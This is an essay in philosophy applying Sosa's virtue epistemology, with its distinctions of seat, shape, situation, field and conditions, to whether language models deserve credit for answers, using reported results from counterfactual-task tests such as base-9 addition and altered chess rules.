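# Condition-relative competences and language models' failures on altered tasks

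## Knowledge as success that a competence explains

Virtue epistemology is a family of theories of knowledge that explain what is good about a belief by what is good about the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* dates the movement to Ernest Sosa's work in the early 1980s. In Sosa's version, a person knows something when she believes the truth about it because of a competence of hers. A competence is a disposition to succeed reliably at a certain kind of attempt under suitable conditions.

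Every competence needs some conditions, but it is not obvious how narrow they can be before the term "competence" loses its meaning. This question has become practical with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they have answered familiar questions well and failed on close variants of them.

A model might correctly answer 42 when a user asks for 27 + 15, then answer 42 again after the user explains that the numerals are now in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry is worth nine. The correct answer is now 43, because seven plus five is twelve, or one nine and three, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Experimenters have reported that some models that add well in base 10 fail in base 9. People may disagree about whether such a model deserves credit for its first answer. One person may say that it could never add and was reciting, and another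 that it can add in base 10 but lacks the different skill of adding in base 9. Deciding between these views requires an account of what makes a success due to a competence.

### The archer and the two gusts

In *Knowing Full Well*, Sosa (2010) compares beliefs to an archer's shots. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target and *adroit* if it manifests the archer's skill. Sosa calls a success *apt* if it manifests the performer's competence. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust pushes the arrow off course, and a second gust pushes it back, so that it lands in the bull's-eye. The shot was skilful and hit the target, but it did not hit *because* it was skilful.

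A shot that the wind carried to the target can still count as skilful. Sosa (2008) explains why in a footnote to *Knowing full well*, a paper with much the same text as the book's opening chapter. At the moment of release, the arrow had an angle, direction and speed that would have taken it to the bull's-eye in relevantly normal conditions. Adroitness therefore depends on the release and accuracy on where the arrow ends up, and a shot is apt only if its adroitness explains its accuracy.

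On this view, belief is a performance that aims at truth. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it is competently formed, and apt if it is true because it is competently formed. Knowledge, at least in its basic grade, is apt belief. Sosa calls this grade "animal" knowledge and places a reflective grade above it.

The account owes much of its appeal to a puzzle that Edmund Gettier raised in 1963, when he showed that a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Linda Zagzebski, Mary sees a familiar figure in her husband's chair and concludes that her husband is in the living room. The figure is actually his brother, whom she had no reason to think was in the country. Her husband is in the room too, but he is asleep in another chair, out of her sight. Mary misidentifies the man through bad luck, and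 her belief turns out true through good luck, as with the arrow and the two gusts.

| Shot | Belief | Accurate | Adroit | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled archer hits in still air | Mary recognises her husband in his chair | yes | yes | yes |
| Two gusts cancel out and the arrow hits | Mary mistakes the brother for her husband, who is elsewhere in the room | yes | yes | no |
| A beginner shoots wildly and hits | A guess happens to be true | yes | no | no |
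| A single gust carries a skilled shot wide | Mary mistakes the brother for her husband, who is out | no | yes | no |

This account of knowledge depends heavily on the word "because", and some critics complain that nobody has said clearly enough what it means to believe the truth because of a virtue. Sosa's 2007 definition of competence partly clarifies this. He defines a competence as a disposition with a basis in the agent that would "in appropriately normal conditions ensure (or make highly likely)" success. He later divides a full competence into seat, shape and situation, which are roughly the lasting skill, the performer's passing state and the surroundings. *Computing Machinery and Knowledge* (2020) has already used this framework to ask whether a computing machine can know. Applying it to the sum in base 9 is a further step that should not be attributed to Sosa.

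### Credit, praise and reliability

To credit a performer with a success, in the sense used here, is to explain the success by the performer's competence. Credit in this sense has little to do with minds. A bridge that withstands a storm gets credit if it stood because it was strong and well made, but not if it stood only because the storm died down at the last minute. Sosa writes that "we credit the puppet, as we do the bridge," provided that the good performance comes from the thing's own state and constitution. He adds that neither is an agent, because neither acts for reasons.

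Giving credit in this sense does not require praise. As Sosa points out, a murderer's shot can be excellent, however deplorable the murder. In the 3:16 AM interview *the virtue epistemologist*, he contrasts the standards internal to an attempt with the norms of obligation and permission. Wayne Riggs, another virtue epistemologist, makes a slightly different distinction, between *praiseworthiness* and *attributability*, and holds that knowledge requires only that the true belief be attributable to the knower as an agent. Attributability, the weaker notion, is plainly the one to use for a language model, since the answer 42 can be attributable to the model without anyone admiring it.

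Credit depends on why a particular attempt succeeded, so a reliable record over many attempts is not enough for it. The archer of the two gusts may hit the target nineteen times in twenty, and she still gets no credit for this hit. Similarly, a high score on a test of base-10 addition does not by itself earn a model credit for any particular answer; the score has to come from something in the model that also produced the answer. Whether credit *requires* reliability is more contested. John Turri argues that it does not, since other achievements do not require it. He points to experiments in which people attributed perceptual and memory knowledge at similar rates, about 80 percent, whether the person got things right one time in ten or nine times in ten. Those results are evidence about the ordinary use of "know", and they do not change Sosa's definition of competence, which includes reliability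 in normal conditions.

Jennifer Lackey raised the best-known objection to tying knowledge to credit, and it bears on language models. In her example, Morris arrives at the station in Chicago and asks a stranger the way to the Sears Tower. The stranger, who knows the city well, gives perfect directions, and Morris believes them. Morris now seems to know where the tower is, but the stranger's competence explains most of the success. If credit goes to whoever contributes the most salient part of the explanation, Morris gets none, and so knowledge does not require credit. Sosa replies that Morris earns partial credit, as a quarterback does for a touchdown pass that manifests the whole team's competence. John Greco replies that credit requires only that one's abilities be appropriately involved. Lackey answers both with a dilemma: a notion of credit either excludes Morris or is loose enough to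 include Mary as well.

A language model gets nearly everything from what people wrote, so it is often in Morris's position. If it answers 42 because its training text contained that sum, most of the credit belongs to the writers. If it correctly adds two arbitrary ten-digit numbers that nobody has ever written side by side, it cannot have copied the answer, and much more of the success must be due to the model. The model's share of the credit therefore varies from sum to sum, even within base 10.

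### Language models in brief

A language model is an artificial neural network, a web of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers produce one. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the network compute the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it:

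P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After each example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. Repeating this over up to trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its responses. To use the model, a person supplies text, called the *prompt*. The model produces a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

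None of this rules out that a model trained to predict words can add. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot add because it only predicts words. The inference confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. A model might have learned to predict the digits after an equals sign by acquiring a procedure for addition or by piecing together remembered sums, since the training objective is compatible with either.

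A model's *training distribution* is the mix of text it was trained on, including how common each kind of text is. A question is familiar to the model to the extent that similar questions are common in that mix. Written text contains many sums in base 10 but few in base 9. Sceptics hold that models succeed mostly on familiar questions and cannot be trusted to generalise far beyond them. The sum in base 9 is a difficult case for a defender of the model because column addition works the same way as in base 10, and only the value of the carry changes.

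How a model is prompted also matters. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, so if it writes down a carry from one column, it can use that carry in the next. People do sums on paper for much the same reason, and we don't take their use of paper as evidence that they can't add.

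### Whether a model believes anything

Sosa defines knowledge as a kind of belief, and it is disputed whether language models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the quickest argument that they do: models reliably give the capital of France, so they know it, and since knowledge is a kind of belief, they believe it. The paper dismisses this argument as too simple, because the real issue is whether a model has internal states that are beliefs. The argument would not help here anyway, since it assumes that models know things.

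Opinions differ widely on whether language models have beliefs. The most sceptical view that Millière and Buckner survey is that talk of a model's beliefs is a category mistake. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think there is good evidence that models represent the world, but doubt that the representations amount to beliefs, partly because answers shift with the wording of the prompt. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models do have beliefs, because people rightly say that models *answer questions*, and answering makes no sense without beliefs and intentions. Attempts to detect beliefs directly from a model's internal activity have gone badly. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested popular methods of training a classifier to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, and found that classifiers trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations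 of those statements.

Applying Sosa's account to a language model assumes that the model's answers are beliefs, or are performances enough like beliefs to be accurate, adroit and apt. Someone who rejects this assumption can still ask whether the answer 42 was right because of a competence in the model, since bridges and puppets can also be credited with performing well, though they have no beliefs. But she can't infer from an apt answer that the model has knowledge.

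### A virtue definition written for language models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restated five philosophical definitions of knowledge so that each could apply to a language model. They count a model as believing a proposition when it assigns the proposition high confidence relative to the alternatives. One of their examples shows that whether a model knows something can depend on the definition. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. It therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires true belief consistent with everything else the model believes. It does know this if knowledge requires true belief with a justification, because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation, which mentioned egg-laying, when they asked for one.

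Under their virtue-based definition, a model M knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, M believes p, and M's cause for believing p "is motivated only by truthfulness".

They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, and asked how far they agreed with an informal statement of each definition. The virtue definition received the most agreement. Among philosophers, 62 percent agreed with it, compared with 47 percent for justified true belief. Among computer scientists, 57 percent agreed with the virtue definition. When asked whether language models know anything now, 54 percent of philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes, while computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34 percent saying yes and 31 percent saying no. When asked whether models could know things in theory, 33 percent of philosophers said no and 24 percent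 said yes.

These numbers are weak evidence. Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, and 11 percent of some 53 philosophers is about six people. The models that respondents had in mind are also well out of date. The totals don't show that philosophers who like the virtue definition deny knowledge to models *because of it*, but they do suggest that a virtue-based approach is not an eccentric place to start.

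The definition differs slightly from Sosa's because it follows Zagzebski, for whom an intellectual virtue involves aiming at the truth. This condition about motivation is hard to apply to a neural network, and Fierro and colleagues concede that how to test for it is an open question. One partial measure they discuss is to exclude facts that a model can still predict after experimenters remove the critical part of the question, on the ground that the model must then be guessing. But this tests where the right answer came from, which has little to do with motives. Sosa requires only that the right answer come from a competence, since thermostats and hearts have aims and can perform well or badly without being motivated by them. If his condition replaces the one about motivation, then M knows p if and only if M believes p, p is true, and the truth of the belief manifests a competence of M's.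 A model that answers 42 in base 10 might well satisfy this definition, and its answer in base 9 counts against it only if the competence should have extended to base 9.

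## Sosa's three conditions: seat, shape and situation

Sosa divides a full competence into three parts, which he illustrates with a driver. Her *seat* is the lasting basis of her skill, which lies in her brain, nervous system and body. Her *shape* is her passing inner condition, such as whether she is awake, sober and alert. Her *situation* is whatever driving requires outside her, such as a dry surface and enough light. A good driver who is asleep, drunk or on a sheet of ice would drive badly, but she has not lost the basis of her skill.

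J. Adam Carter, reviewing Sosa's textbook *Epistemology* (2017) for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the resulting grades of competence. The seat alone is an *innermost* competence. The seat and good shape together make an *inner* competence, and adding a good situation makes the competence *complete*.

| Driver | Innermost | Inner | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and sober, on a dry road | yes | yes | yes |
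| Skilled and sober, on ice | yes | yes | no |
| Skilled but drunk, on a dry road | yes | no | no |
| Never learned to drive, sober, on a dry road | no | no | no |

Two people can disagree about whether the woman on the ice can drive well and both be right, if one means her innermost competence and the other her complete competence. Gómez Alonso (2021) makes the same point in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* about a driver who is sleepy and slightly drunk, or caught in a hurricane.

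### Why failing while drunk does not disprove a skill

A competence is a disposition, so ascribing one means saying what would happen under certain conditions. In *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, a commentary on Sosa's *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling give the rough example of an archer who has an even chance of a bull's-eye whenever he aims at the target. Sosa adds that the performer must be in appropriate shape and appropriately situated. To say this of a driver is roughly to say that *if she tried to drive while in good shape and well situated, she would probably succeed*. A crash on ice does not contradict this, because she was not well situated. A single crash on a dry road does not contradict it either, because she would only probably succeed. Repeated crashes on dry roads while sober, however, would be strong evidence that she cannot drive.

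Buhr and colleagues argue that a drunk archer hasn't lost his skill, because he only has to sober up to use it again, whereas he needed years of training to acquire it. The relevant structures in his brain and body are unchanged, though he can't use them while drunk. This suggests that if a performer recovers quickly and without relearning anything, the problem was probably one of shape. Sosa told Marshall (2016), in *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa*, that a competing archer has almost no control over any of the three factors when her turn comes. She can't choose the distance or the light, wait until she is less tired, or postpone the shot to hone her skill.

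The test leaves the boundary between seat and shape vague. Buhr and colleagues suspect that "shape" is just a label for the inner conditions that a performance needs but that people do not treat as necessary for having the competence. If so, the boundary depends partly on what people decide to call a skill.

A glass wrapped in styrofoam is still fragile, even though it doesn't break when someone drops it. "Fragile" therefore can't simply mean "would break if dropped". Philosophers say that the packing *masks* the glass's fragility. In the same way, alcohol masks the driver's skill without removing it.

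If an object wrapped in styrofoam doesn't break when dropped, we can't conclude that it isn't fragile, but the packing gives us no reason to think that it *is*. An iron pan wrapped the same way wouldn't break either. So someone who claims that a performer has a masked competence needs evidence from attempts without the mask. Successes can also mislead, because an object can appear to have a disposition it lacks. A sturdy cup wired to explode when dropped *mimics* fragility, and its breaking is no evidence of how strong it was.

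### From normal surroundings to a formula

In 1981, long before he named the three conditions, Sosa described an intellectual virtue as a way of forming beliefs that leads to the truth "given the subject's normal state and surroundings". *Sosa’s Epistemology in Perspective*, a survey of his work, treats this as the earliest version of the scheme. "State" corresponds to what he later called shape, and "surroundings" to situation. Sosa added that what is normal depends on the sort of belief. Daylight, for example, is normal for judging colours but makes no difference to mental arithmetic.

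Ten years later Sosa, in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, a chapter of *Knowledge in Perspective* (1991), made the idea more exact. He defined an intellectual virtue as a competence by which a person would mostly reach the truth and avoid error in a field of propositions F, when in conditions C. A subject S believes a proposition P out of intellectual virtue only if there are some F and C such that:

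1. P is in F;
2. S is in C with respect to P; and
3. for any proposition X in F, S would most likely be right if S believed X while in C with respect to X.

Suppose you are looking at a white ball at arm's length in daylight. F contains propositions about the shapes and colours of such objects, and C includes the daylight and the distance. The conditions hold *with respect to* a proposition, so you can be well placed to judge one ball and badly placed to judge another behind your back. You need good light, a favourable angle and an unobstructed view to be right that the thing in front of you is white and round, but you only have to be conscious and consider the matter to be right that you are thinking.

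Sosa then asked why the third clause would hold. Part of the reason is the subject's eyes, brain and nervous system, and part is the surrounding medium and environment. His fuller version therefore adds an inner nature I and an environment E: *because* S has inner nature I and is placed in environment E, S would most likely be right about any X in F relative to which S stood in conditions C.

A standard example in epistemology, the victim of a demon who feeds her false experiences, illustrates the difference between I and E. She may have the same inner nature as anyone else, but she is in the wrong environment. Gómez-Alonso (2016), in *Against a Nomic Virtue Epistemology*, says that her beliefs are still adroit, and that in a more favorable environment they would also be accurate and even apt.

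In the later scheme, the seat is the lasting part of I, shape covers passing inner states, and situation covers whatever C and E require outside the subject. None of the three corresponds to F, the field, which is what the competence is a competence *at*. We have to specify the field before asking whether someone has the right seat, shape and situation.

### The difference between field and conditions

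A field is a set of questions, and conditions concern how a performer is placed to answer them. We can tell them apart by holding the question fixed and seeing what can still change. "Is this ball white?" is the same question at noon and at midnight, so light is a condition. Asking "Is this ball radioactive?" instead changes the question even if the light stays the same, so moving from colour to radioactivity changes the field.

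The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. Someone who misjudges the ball's colour in the dark needs a lamp but no change to her eyesight. A lamp won't help someone who can't tell by looking whether the ball is radioactive; she needs an instrument, and perhaps training in how to use it. Neither failure is evidence that the person can't see colours, though repeated mistakes about colours in good light would be.

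The formula does not always tell us which way to describe a limitation. Consider a child who adds short numbers well and long ones badly. Here are two descriptions of what she can do:

- For every sum, *if the sum is short* and she is alert, she would most likely be right.
- For every *short sum*, if she is alert, she would most likely be right.

The two descriptions yield the same predictions about short sums and none about long ones, so no record of her right and wrong answers could decide between them. The first places shortness among the conditions, which suggests a general competence at addition that long sums impede, whereas the second places it in the field and so ascribes only a competence at short sums.

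The fixed-question test favours the second description, because changing the length of a sum makes it a different sum. But the test isn't decisive, because people do have general skills that fail on long problems. If the child carries correctly from column to column and loses her place only after the sixth, it's natural to say that she can add but her attention fails. It wouldn't be natural to say this if she had memorised the answers to short sums. Choosing between the descriptions therefore requires evidence about how she gets her answers.

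Choosing the field and conditions also requires some restraint, because a performer appears more reliable whenever we remove hard cases from the field or allow only easy conditions. According to G. J. Mattey's lecture notes on a 1985 paper by Sosa, the paper warned against narrowing fields to achieve "pseudoreliability". Sosa also told Marshall that an archer who shot only at targets a foot away would have an unimpressive competence.

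### Who decides which conditions count

Almost any skill works in some combinations of shape and situation and fails in others. In *How competence matters in epistemology* (2010), Sosa asked which combinations define a competence. According to the survey, he answered that this depends partly on the conditions in which a society values good performance. We judge people's eyesight by how well they see when sober, alert and in good light because those are the conditions in which we care about seeing well.

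In the 2017 textbook, Sosa writes that "some prior selection of shape/situation pairs" turns a disposition to succeed into a competence, and that the appropriate pairs vary by domain. Carter illustrates this with a driver who has drunk a gallon of wine and has to drive underwater. We do not test driving competence that way because none of our communities values reliable driving under those conditions.

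The selection can also rule out conditions that improve performance. Sosa holds that the cyclist Lance Armstrong's disposition to succeed stopped being a competence once it depended on drug-induced shape. Carter is less sure. He thinks enhancement alone does not settle the matter, which may also depend on how a person uses the enhancement and, in the case of thinking, on whether she has responsibly integrated it into the rest of her cognition.

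Carter also sees a possible tension in Sosa's view. Sosa says that some facts are of no concern to a performer as such, so a basketball player need not consider whether an earthquake is about to strike. A community's values would seem equally irrelevant to a knower as such, yet on Sosa's account they help determine which dispositions can constitute knowledge. Carter calls this an unusual form of *pragmatic encroachment*, the view that practical matters partly determine whether someone knows.

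Part of the worry goes away if we separate setting a standard from meeting it. A community may decide that good driving means driving well on ordinary roads, but its wishes can't make anyone good at that. Gómez Alonso similarly holds that practical interests may select what a word like "competence" refers to, while the conditions for manifesting the competence, which are built into it, are objective. Some of the worry remains, because a change in what people value could still change who counts as knowing something, even if the person and her surroundings stayed the same.

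### Whether a competence includes its surroundings

When the road freezes, the driver loses her complete competence even though she hasn't changed. This makes complete competence seem *extrinsic*, meaning it depends partly on things outside her. Some philosophers accept that dispositions can be extrinsic. Jennifer McKitrick's examples include a key's power to open a particular lock, which the key would lose if a locksmith changed the lock. Alan Millar ties fine-grained abilities to favourable environments differently, holding that a person exercises such an ability only when she succeeds.

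Gómez Alonso thinks that dispositions belong to their bearers and move with them. He says it would be strange to claim that the glass in styrofoam lacks the power to break. In the 2016 paper he argues that a complete competence is the innermost competence together with what it needs to manifest itself, not an extra competence. Environments can block dispositions or let them operate, but they "never take intrinsic dispositions away nor create them." He rejects McKitrick's examples because he thinks they rest on too liberal an account of properties. He could also say that the key keeps its power to open locks of a certain shape, and that the door no longer has such a lock.

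Both sides of this disagreement can say that the driver on ice has kept her skill and would drive badly. They differ only over whether to say that she temporarily lacks a competence or has one she can't use. The choice matters little when crediting a success, because on either view the success has to come from the seat, with the right conditions in place. It matters more when describing a failure. Someone who says "the model lacks the competence" after a wrong answer may mean only that the conditions were missing, but a listener may think she means the model never had the skill.

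### A language model's seat, shape and situation

Sosa's scheme can be extended to language models, although the extension is not his. The model's weights are the natural candidate for the seat, since they store what it has learned and an ordinary conversation does not alter them. They also remain on disk when nobody is using the model, so a model that is switched off is like the sleeping driver.

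According to Mattey's notes, Sosa observed in 1985 that a basketball and a bicycle tyre can both roll down an incline, although different intrinsic properties ground the disposition, perhaps the ball's roundness and the tyre's cylindrical shape. He identified faculties with dispositions rather than with the underlying properties, because otherwise the ball and the tyre would have different faculties. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter that weights are so unlike a brain, and a person and a network could both be competent at addition while doing it by very different means.

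The settings for choosing each token are a good candidate for shape. The program running a model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities that the model has computed. A setting called *temperature*, written T, adjusts them first:

adjusted probability of a token ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

Suppose that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and that each answer is a single token. At temperature T = 1, it is right 90 percent of the time. At T = 2, the odds of a correct answer fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so it is right 75 percent of the time. At T = 0.5, they rise to 81:1, and it is right almost 99 percent of the time. The weights stay the same throughout, and a user can restore the old setting in seconds, so a bad temperature is more like drunkenness than like never having learned.

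Another candidate is a model's reasoning budget, the amount of text it may write before it answers. Room to write out carries could count as shape, like having time to concentrate, or as situation, like having paper. A third is the content of the *context*, which is all the text available to the model. A long irrelevant conversation might impair a model much as tiredness impairs a driver, and it can be removed without retraining.

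The third condition, situation, would cover the source and kind of question. A question might come from an honest user or from someone trying to mislead the model, and it might be cleanly typed or full of scanning errors. It might also be an everyday problem or an odd puzzle, but here the comparison with the driver's road becomes doubtful. Scanning errors affect how a question reaches the model, while the difference between an everyday problem and an odd puzzle may lie in what the question asks, in which case it belongs to the field.

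The boundary between shape and situation is also harder to draw for a model than for the driver. The ice is outside her and the alcohol is inside her, and she can have either problem without the other. A model receives its instructions, its question and any distracting material as a single sequence of text. A long story placed before a sum is part of the situation when the user sends it. Once the model has processed the story, the results affect every later token, so the story is also part of the model's inner state. The story resembles alcohol in that it comes from outside and changes the inner state, but so does the sum, and nobody would call the question that a person is answering part of her shape.

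This ambiguity does little harm, because the seat is intact whether a failure comes from bad shape or a bad situation. A more serious problem is the lack of agreement on what counts as good shape for a model. By long-established practice, people take driving tests sober and on roads. Testers of models choose a temperature, a budget and a prompt, and a different choice can change whether a failure looks like incompetence or like a competent driver failing a test while drunk.

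### Whether base 9 changes the field or the conditions

Even if testers agreed on the settings, they would still have to classify the change from base 10 to base 9. Under the fixed-question test, it seems to be a change of field. The sum 27 + 15 is 42 in base 10 and 43 in base 9, so these must be different questions.

But numerals are only ways of writing numbers. The base-9 numerals 27 and 15 stand for the numbers we normally write as 25 and 14, and the base-9 answer 43 stands for 39. So 27 + 15 in base 9 adds the same numbers as 25 + 14 in base 10. If the field consists of facts about numbers, then the notation looks like a condition, and an unfamiliar base is like poor light on a familiar object. One can object that the question also asks for a numeral. A person could know that the total is thirty-nine without knowing how to write it in base 9, so competence at the base-9 sum includes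 more than knowing the total.

The field can also be defined as addition in any base that the user states. A clear question that explains the base may then satisfy every condition that the competence needs, and the use of base 9 would not excuse a wrong answer.

| Field | Role of base 9 | What repeated failure in base 9 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sums in base 10 | Outside the field | The model lacks a separate competence; its competence in base 10 is untouched |
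| Facts about sums, however written | A bad condition | Unfamiliar notation may be masking a general ability to add |
| Sums in any stated base | Inside the field, under good conditions | The model lacks a general competence at addition |

High scores in base 10 are compatible with every row. The masking explanation needs particular care because a test can seem to support it without doing so. If a tester translates the problem into base 10 and the model then answers 39, she has removed the supposed mask, but a model that could add only in base 10 would do equally well. A change that leaves the problem in base 9, such as a larger reasoning budget, would provide better evidence. If the same weights then gave the right answers, the earlier failures would look much more like the driver's failures on ice.

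## Failures when the rules of a familiar task are changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how far language models' skills depend on familiar rules. For each of eleven tasks, they gave a model problems under the usual rules, then changed a rule, told the model about the change, and gave it problems of the same kind. In the addition task, for example, they switched from base 10 to base 9. The models also had to predict what a Python program does, write Python programs, find the subject and main verb of a sentence, and judge whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The remaining tasks were to place objects on a map, write code that draws things, give fingerings for guitar or ukulele chords, recall notes from well-known melodies, judge whether chess openings are legal, and play the card game SET.

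Wu and colleagues first released the paper in 2023 and tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and PaLM-2 from Google. These models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The design is still worth understanding in detail because later tests of altered rules share its logic and some of its weaknesses.

### One task under two sets of rules

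Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function

f_w : X → Y

which takes an input x to the right output y under a set of conditions w. For addition, x is a pair of numerals and w includes the base. The *default* w is the one that most examples in the training text assume, and a *counterfactual* w changes something in it. Their own example is 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10. In base 9 it goes like this:

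1. Seven plus two is nine, which is one nine and no ones, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. Nothing is left to add, so write the carried 1 in front.

The answer is 100. The two numerals equal 25 and 56 in base 10, and 100 in base 9 equals 81, their sum. A model that ignored the base would answer 89, which is not a valid base-9 numeral.

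An ordinary test varies x and keeps w fixed, so the model gets different sums, all in base 10. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model could have seen all of them in training. Changing w makes remembered answers useless. If a model has a general method for adding, and the two versions of the task are equally hard, it should do about equally well on both. If it does much worse in base 9, then at least part of what it was doing in base 10 works only in base 10.

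These "conditions" are not necessarily conditions in Sosa's sense. Changing w changes the right answer, so by the fixed-question test it also changes the question. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has the competence but is in bad conditions.

### Whether the model took in the new rule

A model that answers 89 may be unable to add in base 9, or it may not have interpreted the sum as base 9. To distinguish these explanations, Wu and colleagues gave each model a comprehension check, a simpler question introduced by the same statement of the rule. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, 20 comes after 18, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10.

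They asked 200 such questions in each base. Half of the numerals ended in the base's highest digit, so the next number required a carry, and half ended in 0 and required none. The numerals ending in 0 can reveal whether a model carries when it shouldn't, but their answers are the same in base 9 as in base 10, since 21 follows 20 in both. A model that always answered as if in base 10 would therefore score 50 percent in base 9.

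Claude scored 47.5 percent on the base-9 check and PaLM-2 scored 53.5 percent. Both got fewer than 1 percent of the base-9 sums right with chain of thought, but their low scores on the check make it hard to say that they were adding in base 9 and making mistakes. GPT-3.5 scored 77 percent on the check and GPT-4 scored 90 percent. GPT-4 may have done worse on the 100 questions that needed a carry. It made 20 mistakes, and if all of them were on those questions, it got only 80 of them right. Still, its answers clearly followed the rule most of the time, so its failures are the most worth studying.

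### How far GPT-4's scores fell

GPT-4 did worse under the changed rule on every task. The table shows some of its scores, in percent. GPT-4 used chain of thought on all the tasks shown, but not on the check for addition.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule: score | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
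| Complete a SET | Two cards must share a number and the third must differ | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Predict a Python program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Give the coordinates of three objects | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Recall a note of a melody | A key other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
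| Find the subject and main verb | Verb comes first | 76.0 | 69.0 | 95.0 |

With chain of thought, GPT-4 got 60.2 percent of sums right in base 8, 56.5 percent in base 11 and 74.0 percent in base 16. Chain of thought usually helped, but in base 8 GPT-4 did better when it answered directly, getting 82.3 percent right. A tester who tried only one way of asking could therefore have overestimated or underestimated GPT-4's ability to add in base 8 by about 22 points.

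The chess result is the starkest. On the first move of an ordinary game, a knight can jump from g1 to f3. When knights and bishops swap starting squares, a bishop stands on g1, and the nearest knight, on f1, can reach e3 or g3 but not f3. Wu and colleagues generated 400 openings, half legal and half illegal, so guessing would get about 50 percent right. GPT-4 scored 53.6 percent after the swap, too close to chance to show any ability, although it correctly said where the knights and bishops started every time. The other three models scored between 48.5 and 60.2 percent under the ordinary rules, so they showed little skill at the task even without the swap.

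The logic task had one of the smaller drops. In the usual version, the premises mostly agree with common sense. For example, corgis are mammals and mammals are animals, so corgis are animals. In the variant, the premises might be that corgis are reptiles and reptiles are plants, so corgis are plants. GPT-4 got 80 of 81 problems right in the first version and 67 in the second. The rules of logic are the same in both, so this variant differs slightly from the others in that it tests whether a model can reason from premises that contradict common sense.

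When the compass was turned by 180 degrees, GPT-4 correctly stated where each direction now pointed in every check question, but it placed all three objects correctly only 9 percent of the time. This score somewhat understates its performance, since one misplaced object makes the whole answer wrong, but GPT-4 still placed only 36 percent of individual objects correctly.

PaLM-2 did much better on the same task. It scored 84 percent with the ordinary compass, 95 percent with north and south swapped, 80 percent with east and west swapped, and 91 percent with the compass turned by 180 degrees, but only 38 percent when the compass was turned by 90 degrees in either direction. Swapping opposite directions or turning the compass by 180 degrees only changes the signs of coordinates, whereas a 90-degree turn also exchanges the two axes. PaLM-2 seems to have handled the sign changes but not the exchange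 of axes.

This shows that a model can carry a skill over to a changed rule, and that the model that scores best under the usual rule need not be the one that can. It also makes it harder to explain GPT-4's score of 9 percent by saying that a reversed compass is intrinsically difficult for language models, since a model that was weaker on most of the other tasks had no trouble with it.

### Which changes did the most damage

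Models generally did better on the more common variants. They usually did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. The exception was Claude with chain of thought, which did worse in base 8 than in base 11, though it got fewer than 5 percent right in both. GPT-4's best result with a retuned guitar was for "drop D", a tuning guitarists often use. Swapping north and south usually hurt performance less than other changes to the compass, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is because some graphics libraries flip the vertical axis.

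They call this a "memorization-like effect". Models that were recalling answers would produce this pattern, but practice has the same effect on people. A guitarist who often plays in drop D will play better in it than in a tuning she has never tried, but that doesn't mean she has memorised every chord. The pattern shows that exposure matters, but not what the models gained from it.

Models also sometimes do better on variants closer to the default. When Wu and colleagues retuned the guitar's A string to B, GPT-4 got 24.2 percent of chords right. The score fell to 14.2 percent when they raised the string further, to C, and to 10 percent when they also raised the D string to F. But GPT-4 got only 12.5 percent right when they moved just the lowest string from E to F, the smallest change of all. Closeness hardly mattered in arithmetic, where scores in bases 9 and 11, the nearest to 10, were among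 the lowest.

A third pattern is more favourable to the models. Scores under the usual and the changed rule tended to rise and fall together. Chords that GPT-4 found easy on an ordinary guitar were mostly easier on a retuned one, and models that did well on a default task mostly did better on its variants, the compass task being the main exception. Lengthening the sums lowered GPT-4's scores in every base:

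| Digits in each number | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 87.1 | 56.8 | 32.2 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 83.4 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

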